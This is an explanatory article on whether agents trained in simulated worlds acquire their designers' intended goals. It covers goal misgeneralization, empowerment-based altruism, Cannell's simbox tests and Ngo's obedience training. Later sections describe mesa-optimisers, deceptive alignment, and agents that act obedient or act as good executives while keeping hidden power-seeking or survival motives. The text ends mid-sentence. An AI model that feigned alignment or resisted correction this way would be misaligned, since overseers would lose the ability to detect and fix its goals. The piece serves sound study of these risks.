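# Do AI agents trained in simulated worlds acquire the goals their designers intended?

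## What would it mean for a simulated world to give an agent a goal?

In AI research, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, then observes what has changed and chooses again. Developers train many such agents in simulated environments, which are artificial worlds or tasks with their own rules and scoring, where a mistake wastes only computer time. The simplest are grid mazes. Ray's *Key concepts*, a guide to a software library for this kind of training, counts driving simulators, robot control and games with many agents among the most complex. Agents built on language models can train in simulated workplaces, such as a mock software company with a code repository, bug reports and automatic tests that every fix must pass.

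Developers train an agent to solve simulated mazes so that it will pursue a certain goal elsewhere. It is an open question when training gives the agent that goal rather than only good scores.

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by making actions more likely when higher reward followed them. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. In practice the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. An episode is one run through the environment from start to finish. The reward function is the formula or grader that scores what happens during the episode (in Ray's example, +5 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise), and the return is the episode's total reward.

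Suppose developers want an agent that harvests ripe fruit, so they build a virtual orchard to train it in. Each episode is one working day. For each fruit it meets, the agent receives a colour reading and a sugar reading, and it can pick the fruit or move on. The reward function adds a point for each ripe fruit picked and subtracts one for each unripe fruit picked. The artwork happens to make every ripe fruit red and every unripe fruit green, and nothing else in the orchard is red.

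### Reinforcement and selection

Reinforcement works on a single policy. The agent plays some episodes, choosing its actions partly at random. The training program then adds up the reward and adjusts the parameters so that the actions that went well become more probable. OpenAI's *Part 3* derives the simplest version of this adjustment, the policy-gradient update:

θ_new = θ + α · ĝ, where ĝ = (1/N) Σ_episodes Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · R

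Here θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of episodes, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) for the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in situation s_t. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. R is the episode's return, and α sets the size of the step. A common refinement replaces R with the reward received after the action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the update as raising the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering it for actions that lead to low returns.

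Suppose, for example, that the orchard policy multiplies the colour reading by one weight and the sugar reading by another, adds the results, and uses the standard logistic curve to convert the sum into a probability of picking. Ripe fruit reads +1 on both scales and unripe fruit −1 on both. Both weights start at zero, so the agent picks any fruit with probability 50%. If it picks a ripe one and earns a point, then with α = 0.1 each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and the probability of picking the next ripe fruit goes up to about 52.5%. The two weights will keep rising by equal amounts for as long as redness and sugar occur together, however long the training lasts.

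Selection works on a population. A designer might let a hundred orchard agents with different parameters each work for a day, keep the twenty with the highest totals, make five copies of each with small random changes, and repeat. Nobody calculates which action earned which point, because selection uses only each agent's total for the day. Biological evolution works roughly this way, with surviving offspring in place of points.

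Reinforcement assigns credit more finely than selection does, but both respond only to what an agent did and how it scored. They treat two agents the same if both pick the same fruit, even for different reasons. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives an example close to the orchard one. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

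### Reward and what the agent is after

OpenAI's course states that the agent's goal is to maximise its cumulative reward. That describes the problem the training program solves well, but it may be a poor description of the trained agent. In the short sample program that accompanies the course, the function that chooses an action receives only the observation. The program stores the rewards in a separate list and uses them later to compute the update. The trained agent could therefore keep picking fruit in a world with no reward function.

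Turner therefore suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", a signal that reshapes the agent but that the agent need not represent or pursue. This means that nobody can infer an agent's goal from its reward function. Turner also makes a stronger, empirical prediction, that agents trained this way will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. That prediction could be wrong without affecting the first point. An agent that knows how its training works might well aim at whatever it believes the grader rewards, a pattern called reward-seeking that matters most for language-model agents.

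Developers might want training to give an agent a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent favours and acts to bring about. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue during training and after it. In the orchard, that goal assigns high numbers to outcomes with ripe fruit in the basket.

The other candidate is an accurate agent model, an internal means of predicting what somebody else knows, wants or will do. If a second picker in the orchard wants pears but has not yet noticed the pear tree behind the shed, an agent that can work this out will plan its day better and score higher, whether its goal is to leave the pears to the other picker or to strip the tree first. Behaving well in training, understanding what others want and being motivated by the intended goal are therefore separate things,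 and evidence that an agent does one is often weak evidence that it does the next.

### Ripe fruit or red things

Some readers are reasonably uneasy about saying that a program "wants" something. The usual defence is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises it, calling a system a goal-directed agent is a description that fits more or less well, and there is no observer-independent truth about whether the system is one. In this spirit, a learned goal is the outcome that best explains and predicts a trained agent's choices, including its choices in new situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can then be objective. That may be right, but the developers of the orchard agent can accept it as long as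 the goal they attribute to the agent predicts what it will pick next year.

A proxy goal is one that earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended goal. For example, "red things" is a proxy for "ripe fruit" if watching the agent pick in the training orchard cannot show which of the two it is pursuing. To tell them apart, observers have to watch the agent out of distribution, in situations unlike those in training. A new situation is not always enough, as the first row below shows.

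| What the observers arrange | An agent that wants ripe fruit | An agent that wants red things |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe red apples on unfamiliar trees | Picks them | Picks them |
| A ripe green pear beside an unripe red apple | Takes the pear | Takes the apple |
| A red ball caught in the branches | Leaves it | Takes it |
| An unripe green fruit with a falsely high sugar reading | Picks it | Leaves it |

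Real agents may not fit either column. The policy with two equal weights would favor neither the pear nor the apple, and an agent that wanders aimlessly among green pears may just be unable to act competently there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) distinguishes policies that act incompetently in new situations from policies that competently pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example of the second kind comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which agents kept running to the end of the level after experimenters had moved the coin.

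### Do its choices fit one ranking of outcomes?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical version of the informal test in the table. It starts with a candidate utility function U and models the agent as picking each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected U). Here β represents how reliably the agent optimises U, and is set to the value that best predicts the agent's choices. The score is the average log-probability of the agent's actual choices under this model, minus the average log-probability under random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always does so, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

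In the training orchard, an agent that always chooses ripe fruit over unripe scores 0.69 for "ripe fruit" and 0.69 for "red things". If half of its choices are changed to ripe green pears against unripe red apples, and it always takes the pear, it still scores 0.69 for "ripe fruit" but zero for "red things", because redness now predicts its choices no better than chance.

This is a good test, but its result depends on which candidate goals and situations are included. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets a perfect score for some utility function over its own actions, but such a score only means that the agent's goal was to do whatever it did. The test may also miss an agent's actual goal because nobody thought to include it.

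That second worry is realistic. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes, many of them to reach a yellow line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of those agents chose the gem, which suggested that they cared about colour rather than shape. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. The network receives each image as three grids, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. Agents that had learned to find their target in the green grid seem to have favoured the green line, while those that relied on the red grid favoured the gem. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and its training mazes. Neither "wants yellow things" nor "wants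 lines" described the agents correctly. The colour-grid explanation is also incomplete, because in a later version of the experiment, agents' preferences between green and red lines explained only 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line.

Another gap is how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The test also checks for a single ranking, and an agent may not have one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. Once the cheese could be anywhere, the network headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Finally,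 an agent with quite different aims could choose well for as long as doing so served those aims.

### Is there a matching representation, and does changing it change the choices?

These gaps are a reason to look inside the agent's network. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes and predictions about which actions lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels (grids of internal activity) about halfway through the maze network and found eleven that track where the cheese is.

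Finding a representation in an agent does not show how the agent uses it. An agent might track cheese in order to avoid it. Searching for representations also leaves the orchard's ambiguity unresolved, because a unit that detects redness and a unit that detects ripeness respond to exactly the same training fruit.

A search can also fail to find a goal that an agent has. Different networks may implement the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small classifiers on one of two tasks, and a second classifier, given only their weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. These were toy networks, not agents, so the result is weak evidence. Their other example is stronger. In it, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Cheese is its goal partly because of the maze, so inspecting the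 mouse alone would not reveal that goal.

If an agent has a goal, then changing its representation of the goal, or its beliefs about the route there, should change what it does. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in the eleven channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred move at the crucial junction changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels steer the network mostly through the cheese's location, though the 11% shows that they carry other information too. Setting a single activation by hand could send the agent to some chosen spots but not others. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network evidently has other ways of finding it.

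An agent with mistaken beliefs can look like an agent with a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through grid mazes to a goal square, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the model's internal map.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests mistaken beliefs rather than a different goal. Some of those matches will be due to chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to imprecise decoding.

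The experimenters had less success editing the model's internal activity. Their edits changed its choices only when applied to every layer at once, even though a decoder could read the map from a single layer. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a goal is absent. Even when an edit works, it shows only which internal signal the choices depend on. To learn whether that signal stands for ripeness or redness, experimenters would still have to test the orchard agent with a green pear.

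## Why might a simulated society produce agents with the right goals?

Developers who want an agent to help people could fill its simulated world with other agents that have wants of their own, and hope that living among them shapes what the agent comes to want. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes raising agents that learn what others value and then come to value it themselves. *Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020) has a less ambitious goal, which is agents that do what humans tell them. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, and both offer arguments rather than experiments.

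### Starting with empowerment

A new agent in a rich world may act for a very long time before it earns any reward. Human babies are similar, since any children of their own are decades away. Cannell thinks both need an interim goal, and he suggests empowerment.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its later observations:

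E = max_p(a) I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's next n actions and S is its sensor reading after the last of them. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits the reading gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on those actions, so empowerment measures how much the agent could affect the reading, whatever it actually does.

When each sequence of actions has one definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or step in four directions can reach 5 cells in one move and 13 in two, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An immovable box nearby lowers the value by blocking paths, and death reduces it to zero. A box that the agent can see and push raises the value, because the agent can also choose where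 the box ends up.

A picker in the orchard gains empowerment by finding the key to the gate, whether it prefers apples or pears. Knowledge, resources and allies similarly help with almost any long-term goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Cannell relies on it. The same advantages also help with bad goals, and Cannell describes empowerment by itself as "obviously unaligned and unsafe".

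Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, doubts that human motives work this way, because infants cannot calculate which actions will empower them. He thinks the genome instead supplies many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, which together roughly approximate a drive for empowerment but can lead to different behavior in new surroundings. In replies quoted in the post, Cannell answers that infants learn by seeking information and control, and come to care about social status because their parents' states of mind affect so much of what happens to them. Byrnes believes the status drive is innate.

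Cannell's proposal does not depend on winning the dispute over whether babies have an empowerment objective, since designers can program one either way. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) lists many artificial agents that learned to use keys, open doors or play games from approximations of empowerment alone. The dispute matters more for the next stage, where Cannell wants to copy the mechanisms behind human altruism. Byrnes guesses that humans have something like 30 separate innate social reactions and that Cannell would say 5. If the higher number is right, designers have much more to reverse engineer.

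### From knowing what others want to wanting it

Much of what happens to an agent in a society depends on the other agents, and inferring their goals helps it predict what they will do. Cannell expects a capable agent to learn this as a by-product of getting by, and treats it as the easy part, something developers "get for free" in a suitable social environment. The general task of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Whether agents that train together form accurate models of one another is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in a separate body of experiments.

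The hard part, on Cannell's own account, is connecting what the agent knows about others to what motivates it. An agent that has worked out where the other picker's pears are can still strip the tree first. Cannell would replace the agent's utility function with a weighted average of the utilities it attributes to others:

U = Σ_i w_i · Û_i

Û_i is the agent's estimate of how good an outcome is for agent i. The weight w_i depends on how well disposed agent i is towards others, and perhaps on how accurate the estimate is. The formula is simple, but the estimates form during learning, and nobody knows in advance when they will form or where they will be among the network's billions of connections. Cannell calls this a circuit grounding problem.

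The proposed solution is "correlation-guided proxy matching". A "proxy" here is a crude built-in detector, not a proxy goal. Cannell's example is the newborn's face detector, which responds to little more than a smiley face but is good enough to help the brain find the much better face recognition it learns later. In the orchard, suppose the second picker tends to whistle when the day is going well. The procedure could then run as follows.

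1. The designers build in a fixed circuit that detects whistling.
2. The agent spends its early life pursuing its own empowerment. Its network learns to predict the world, and one of the circuits that form tracks how well the other picker is doing.
3. The training program compares the detector's activity with that of the learned circuits. A circuit that tracks the weather is active at unrelated times. The circuit that tracks the other picker's fortunes is active at mostly the same times as the detector.
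4. The program connects the matching circuit to the agent's utility function, so that the agent now favours outcomes in which the other picker does well.
5. The learned circuit keeps improving. Eventually it registers that the picker is in trouble from a dropped ladder and a long silence, and the agent's new motive improves along with it. Meanwhile the weight on the agent's own empowerment shrinks.

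Cannell thinks evolution attached lust, fear and love to learned concepts in roughly this way, and Byrnes considers the idea "very much on the right track". As a shortcut for artificial agents, Cannell suggests that developers could train some early agents, use interpretability tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' utility, and install those circuits as the built-in detectors of the next generation.

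The match can only be as good as the correlations in the training world. The orchard agent will probably also learn a circuit that represents whistling itself, and that circuit will match a whistle detector better than any circuit for the picker's welfare. The agent would then want to hear whistling. This is the same problem as with red things and ripe fruit, but inside the network. Cannell requires only that the detector's activity distinguish its target from every other circuit, but that is hard when the cue and what it stands for nearly always occur together. Reusing a circuit from an earlier agent avoids dependence on a single cue, but developers then have to recognise the right circuit by inspection and be right about what it represents.

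Even the right circuit may not produce the right behaviour. In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Byrnes points out that a person distressed by someone else's helplessness can relieve the distress by helping, but also by avoiding thinking about the other person or no longer counting them as someone who matters. Byrnes wants to see the exact proxy before believing that the distress will reliably lead to helping.

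The timing of the switch from selfish to altruistic motives also matters. Cannell warns that if it comes too early, the agent may learn poorly or understand others badly, and if it comes too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Peter McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, expected an AGI to resist the change if developers waited too long. Cannell replied that an agent raised in a suitably primitive world would have no concept of developers or utility functions, and McCluskey, on reflection, could not see how it would resist. McCluskey's other worry is harder to answer. Evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the genetic nudges that make human altruism work, and nobody knows how many simulated societies it would take to find substitutes.

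### Empowering others instead

People's values are complicated, and a learned model of them may be wrong in ways that matter. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell therefore proposes a simpler goal for the agent, which is to maximise other people's empowerment and let them decide how to use it. Cannell describes an early test by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a small grid world opened a door for a second agent without knowing its goal, because the open door gave that agent more places to go. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward, because there were fewer options inside the tunnel.

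Byrnes sees the same fault on a larger scale. People want options largely so they can use them up, by spending money or settling down. An AI that values humanity's future options would prefer that people never use them up, and might change people so that they no longer wanted to. Cannell replies that the AI could maximise human empowerment as of a set date, such as 2048, so that its goal would not depend on what people did with that power afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this avoids the specific problem. Cannell would also give the AI a learned model of people's short-term values, which is sensible but brings back some of the difficulty that empowerment was meant to avoid.

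It also matters whose empowerment the assistant is rewarded for. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in randomly generated 5×5 grid worlds that contained a simulated user and a simulated bystander. The assistant's reward was a version of the user's empowerment. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, it left the bystander less empowered than a randomly acting assistant would have. In some layouts, it stayed on the bystander's goal.

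A second set of assistants inferred the user's goal and helped with that instead. When these assistants could also freeze the bystander, they disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts. Evidently, a better grasp of what one person wants can make an agent worse for others. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but left the user significantly worse off.

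### Scoring agents that do not know about the test

Cannell does not expect anyone to get the design right the first time, and so wants to test many designs in "simboxes", short for simulation sandboxes. These would range from simple text adventures to elaborate fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology, so that agents can acquire dangerous powers without learning anything about computers.

Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which an agent steers the world in the direction others would steer it if they could. To measure it, developers would put an agent in situations where its choice matters a great deal to the agents around it. Panels of human judges would see the agent's thoughts as well as its actions and score what it did. Developers would then train narrow AI systems to predict the judges' ratings and use those systems to score many more cases.

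The most promising designs would face a final test, in which an agent that has won supreme power in its world can either give up its own life to resurrect and permanently empower all the others or keep the power for itself. Cannell also suggests running several worlds in parallel, copying out all the agents who did not win, including the dead ones, and asking them which of the finished worlds they would like to live in. A winner scores well if the agents it defeated would choose its world. The idea resembles the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which assesses a decision by its effect on everyone else.

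An agent that suspects it is being tested has a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell worries less about agents escaping than about religion, because agents that believe in a final judgement would act kindly to pass it. The designers would therefore create worlds where agents don't believe in an afterlife that rewards altruism. This doesn't settle whether developers could keep capable agents unaware of the simulation.

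The agents never receive their scores, which Cannell counts as protection against deception because an agent cannot learn to please judges it does not know exist. But the developers use the scores to decide which designs to keep, and this favours designs whose agents look altruistic to the judges, whether or not they are. Access to the agents' thoughts would help the judges tell the difference, if they can interpret those thoughts.

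After a successful simbox test, developers would use the winning design to train a new agent in the real world rather than release the simulated agents, so the results have to carry over from one world to the other. Byrnes strongly supports simbox testing but regards it as an extra layer of protection. The simulated worlds differ from ours on purpose, and the same training procedure might produce altruists in a world without computers and something else in a world full of them. Cannell answers that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 are about equally aligned with one another. That is some evidence that the human mechanism is robust, but much weaker evidence that an artificial imitation would be.

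Realistic simulations are also expensive. McCluskey thinks a simulated village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but that a larger society would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders. A reader of the review objected that the test is uninformative unless the other inhabitants are also intelligent and humanlike, so developers would need humanlike minds before they could run it.

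Another critic objected that developers cannot give a sealed world the internet, which is full of information about computers and AI, so they would have to simulate a civilisation for long enough to generate substitute data. Cannell answers that agents can learn from their own experience, as game-playing agents do. A hundred copies running in parallel would accumulate twenty years of experience in about ten weeks. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design anyway, they can do all of them in simboxes and need only one extra run outside. Cannell estimated that this run would take about 10²⁵ operations and cost less than $10 million.

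This arithmetic assumes that AGI will come from agents that grow up in virtual worlds. In 2022, Cannell thought the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was unlikely to reach AGI in its existing form. Developers have since mostly built on language models instead. The strongest agents of 2026 start out as language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and the critic's objection still applies to agents like these.

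### Rewarding obedience

Ngo also imagines agents that grow up in a large virtual world, competing and cooperating over something trivial such as virtual food. Their interesting abilities would come from interacting with one another, and the reward function would have little to do with what their designers care about. Because even identifying desirable behaviour in such a world is hard, Ngo proposes training the agents to obey human instructions, a motive that would be useful anywhere. Humans, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the virtual world, and the agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying.

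The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that an agent can't score well by ignoring them. Suppose an agent gains a point for each instruction it obeys and loses one for each it disobeys, and 90 out of 100 instructions coincide with gathering food. An agent that ignores the instructions and just gathers food scores 90 − 10 = 80, while a perfectly obedient agent scores 100. If only 50 coincide, the agent that just gathers food scores 0. For the same reason, Ngo would include some instructions that people would never want carried out in reality.

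Readers of *Multi-agent safety* found several ways that training simulated agents to obey instructions could go wrong. If a program checks obedience to "jump" by timing how long agents stay off the ground, it will select agents that leap off cliffs. Agents may also learn to exploit one another by imitating the voice in the sky that gives instructions and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in exactly the usual format, which would prepare them poorly for taking orders from real people. Ngo intends agents to obey the spirit of an instruction, but somebody still has to score whether they do.

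The more serious objection is that an agent might obey only as a means to something else. If disobedient agents die, those that want to live will obey, and they may stop when the threat is gone. A second commenter made the same point about agents that first learn to value survival and resources. To start obeying, such an agent only has to infer that obedience helps it get them, while valuing obedience for its own sake would require a new motive. In the example above, such an agent would score 100 whichever instructions the designers chose.

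Ngo accepted that this was a concern and gave two replies. The first is that, although a little training at the end is unlikely to dislodge entrenched motives, instructions could start 20% of the way through training instead of 99%. By comparison, the last 10,000 years of civilisation make up far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. These figures are only illustrative, and how early the instructions would need to start is an empirical question.

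The second reply is that designers can use instructions to test the agent for particular ulterior motives. This could work, but only if obeying would defeat the motive being tested. An agent that obeys to stay alive has no reason to walk off a cliff when told to, so that instruction would expose it. But an order to hand over today's food would not expose an agent that expects to be rewarded with more food tomorrow for its loyalty.

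### Why ignorance might favour obedience

In a follow-up the same year, Ngo suggested changing the training world so that agents have better reasons to listen. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker gets the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands. The task changes often, sometimes in the middle of an episode, so the worker has to keep listening. The worker also works with many different planners so that it doesn't just learn one planner's habits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies games where only the human knows the goal, gives a formal reason why using many planners matters, which is that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole way of choosing actions.

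Specialisation helps because it leaves the worker with less to gain from acting alone. Suppose the planner sees the entire orchard and names the right tree 90% of the time, while the worker, who sees only the nearest branches, would guess right 60% of the time. Obeying then earns an average of 0.9 points per attempt, and disobeying earns 0.6. Ngo expects similar pressure in worlds where agents get most of their knowledge from others, or where tasks need so much coordination that the group punishes anyone who goes off alone.

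In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant similar to Ngo's worker, except that it watched its partner's actions instead of receiving commands. It helped a simulated human build houses in a version of Minecraft, and shared the human's reward but could not see the plan. A standard RL algorithm learned to place almost no blocks, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its reward. Even the best variant of that algorithm contributed only about 7% of the target house.

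Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network specifically to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and had the assistant plan with those predictions. This version contributed 27% and reduced the human's own building actions from about 200 to 158. It also saved real players work. The assistant therefore had a good reason to model the person, because they shared a reward and the person's goal was hidden, but ordinary training did not produce a useful model on its own.

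Ngo was unsure that the planner-and-worker scheme would work. Workers might learn to obey artificial planners but not humans, who are very different and too expensive to include in more than a small part of training. The obedience also depends on the planner knowing better than the worker. If the worker's own judgement in the orchard improved to 95%, it would earn more by disobeying, and a worker trained across many such cases could learn to follow whoever knows best. Such a worker would usually follow the planner in training, but would follow its own judgement once it knew more than the people instructing it.

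## Why might rewarding the right behaviour instil a different goal?

As long as the planner knows best, a worker that follows whoever knows best gets exactly the same reward as one that obeys the planner, so the reward does not favour either goal. Many other pairs of goals are also rewarded equally in training, and several arguments about AI risk start from this fact. The arguments differ on which goal training is likely to produce instead of the intended one, and some are much better than others.

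### What decides between goals that score the same

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a rough picture of how training treats two candidate goals:

odds after training = odds before training × (how well goal A fits the rewarded behaviour ÷ how well goal B fits it)

If both goals fit the training data equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at their starting value. Which goal the learner acquires then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The design of the network, its starting parameters, the update rule and the way the inputs are encoded all affect this bias.

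A minor change to the data can bias the orchard agent towards colour. Its colour and sugar readings both ran from −1 to +1, and its two weights grew equally. Suppose an engineer who is tidying up the data rescales the colour reading to run from −2 to +2, leaving the reward function unchanged. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its reading, so the colour weight now grows twice as fast. The colour weight also multiplies a reading twice as large, so colour counts four times as much as sugar in the agent's choices. When the sugar weight reaches 0.5, the colour weight is 1. A ripe green pear then gives a total of 1 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, and the agent picks it with a probability of only 18%. An unripe red apple gives +1.5, and the agent picks it 82% of the time. The agent still does as well as before in the training orchard.

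Such biases are much harder to trace in a large network. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, changing the random seed alone was enough to change what an agent preferred. A bias can also favour the goal the designers intended. An agent built on a language model has learned from much text about why people pick fruit, so it may learn to seek "ripe" more readily than "red". The ambiguity therefore doesn't mean that agents will learn the wrong goal, but developers who want the right one need to either understand the bias or change the training world so that the two properties no longer coincide.

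### Agents that search for ways to meet an objective

The orchard agent only reacts to readings. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), considers what happens if training produces an agent that plans. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, although people optimised its shape to keep water in. RL training is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that earn high reward. The policy it finds may or may not be an optimiser itself.

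If the policy is also an optimiser, it has its own objective, which may differ from the reward function. Hubinger and colleagues call such a policy a mesa-optimiser and divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means getting the reward function to match what the designers want, and inner alignment means getting the policy's objective to match the reward function.

Varied training worlds are one reason to expect learned optimisers. An agent can memorise a route through an orchard that never changes. If it trains in a thousand different orchards, memorising a route for each would take many parameters, while one procedure that plans a route from a map would work in all of them, and in orchards the agent had never seen. Developers who want capable agents have good reason to vary the worlds, so they may end up with agents that plan.

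The reward depends on the agent's behaviour, not on the objective it plans with. In one of the paper's examples, designers reward a robot for a clean floor, but the robot's objective is to have a lot of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, collecting dust also cleans the floor. Later the robot may discover that it can get a lot of dust from a potted plant. An agent that only reacts to familiar situations might have bumped into the pot and stopped, so the ability to plan is part of what makes the mistaken objective harmful.

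Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well in training to stop training from changing its objective. Such an agent must care about what happens after the current round of updates, know something about what training rewards, and expect training to end eventually. A small maze-solving network meets none of these conditions.

An agent can have a hidden wrong goal without being deceptive in this sense. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that models how reward-seeking might emerge, one reader imagined an AI that was supposed to promote dumbbells but learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It would behave well throughout training without thinking about reward, because its plans would sell many dumbbells. Another reader replied that developers might overlook such an agent, but that it wouldn't resist their attempts to find the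 fault. To protect its goal from training, it would have to reason about how training works.

The learned-optimisation argument is weakest in assuming that a policy has an objective at all. Mini and colleagues' maze network, which heads for both the cheese and the corner, looks more like two competing habits than a search with one aim. Hubinger and colleagues showed that a learned objective could differ from the reward function, but not how often training produces one.

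### Motives that outlast their usefulness

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo predicts more specifically which wrong goals to expect in agents that spend nearly all of their training competing in a virtual world and then receive a little training for a real job, such as running a company.

Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any contest, so the long first phase rewards them repeatedly, and an agent may come to want resources for their own sake. The developers then train it to be a chief executive who doesn't hoard. The agent could lose its old motive, or it could keep the motive and work out that the best way to gather resources in the long run is to act like a good chief executive until it has more power. The developers would see the same good behaviour in both cases. Ngo thinks the agent is more likely to keep the motive because, as with the obedience training, that takes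 only one extra inference, whereas losing it means removing a long-reinforced goal.

Ngo's claim is about how an agent gets its goals, whereas instrumental convergence is about what an agent will find useful once it has a goal. Ngo's claim also doesn't depend on anybody rewarding the wrong behaviour, because the designers may have wanted agents to collect food in a virtual contest.

The comparison between one inference and one goal is less convincing than it first appears, because training strengthens whatever preceded higher reward, however many inferences that took. If the scheming executive and the loyal one earn exactly the same reward, training favours neither, which supports Ngo's view that the old motive could survive. But real schemers make mistakes, and each time the agent takes company money during training and loses reward for it, the motive gets a little weaker. Even a perfect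 schemer's motive may not last, because a rule such as "seize power when nobody can stop you" never earns reward in training, and the parts of the network that implement it may decay or be put to other uses. An agent that spends years doing nothing except earning reward may end up simply wanting reward. Nobody can work out from first principles how long an entrenched motive lasts.

The first step of Ngo's argument is also questionable. A good planner gathers resources when they are useful and stops when they aren't, so an agent that found resources useful in training need not come to want them for their own sake. If it does, though, the consequences can be severe, as a simple mathematical argument shows.

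### A small reward for standing on the ladder

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them to be healthy. If the assistant assumes the first, it will cook more vegetables, and if it assumes the second, it will look for healthier ice cream.

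To show how badly such a mistake can turn out, they analyse a world with only three states. In an orchard version of this world, the agent waits for fruit to ripen, which takes 100 steps on average and earns nothing. It then spends a step on a ladder and loses 1. From there it can reach the fruit, earn 20 and go back to waiting, or it can stay on the ladder and lose 1 for every further step. The best policy is to repeat the whole cycle, which takes 102 steps on average and earns a net 19, or about 0.19 per step.

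Now suppose the designers notice that the agent always spends time on the ladder before a harvest, and give it +1 for each step there instead of −1. Going round the cycle then earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while standing on the ladder for ever earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward never picks another fruit, and by the designers' real standard it scores −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world. A ladder reward of just over 0.2 would be enough to cause this.

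Marklund and colleagues define the mistake generally. Write r for the true reward of a state and V for its value, which is how much better or worse than average the agent can expect to do from that state onwards if it acts well. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling,

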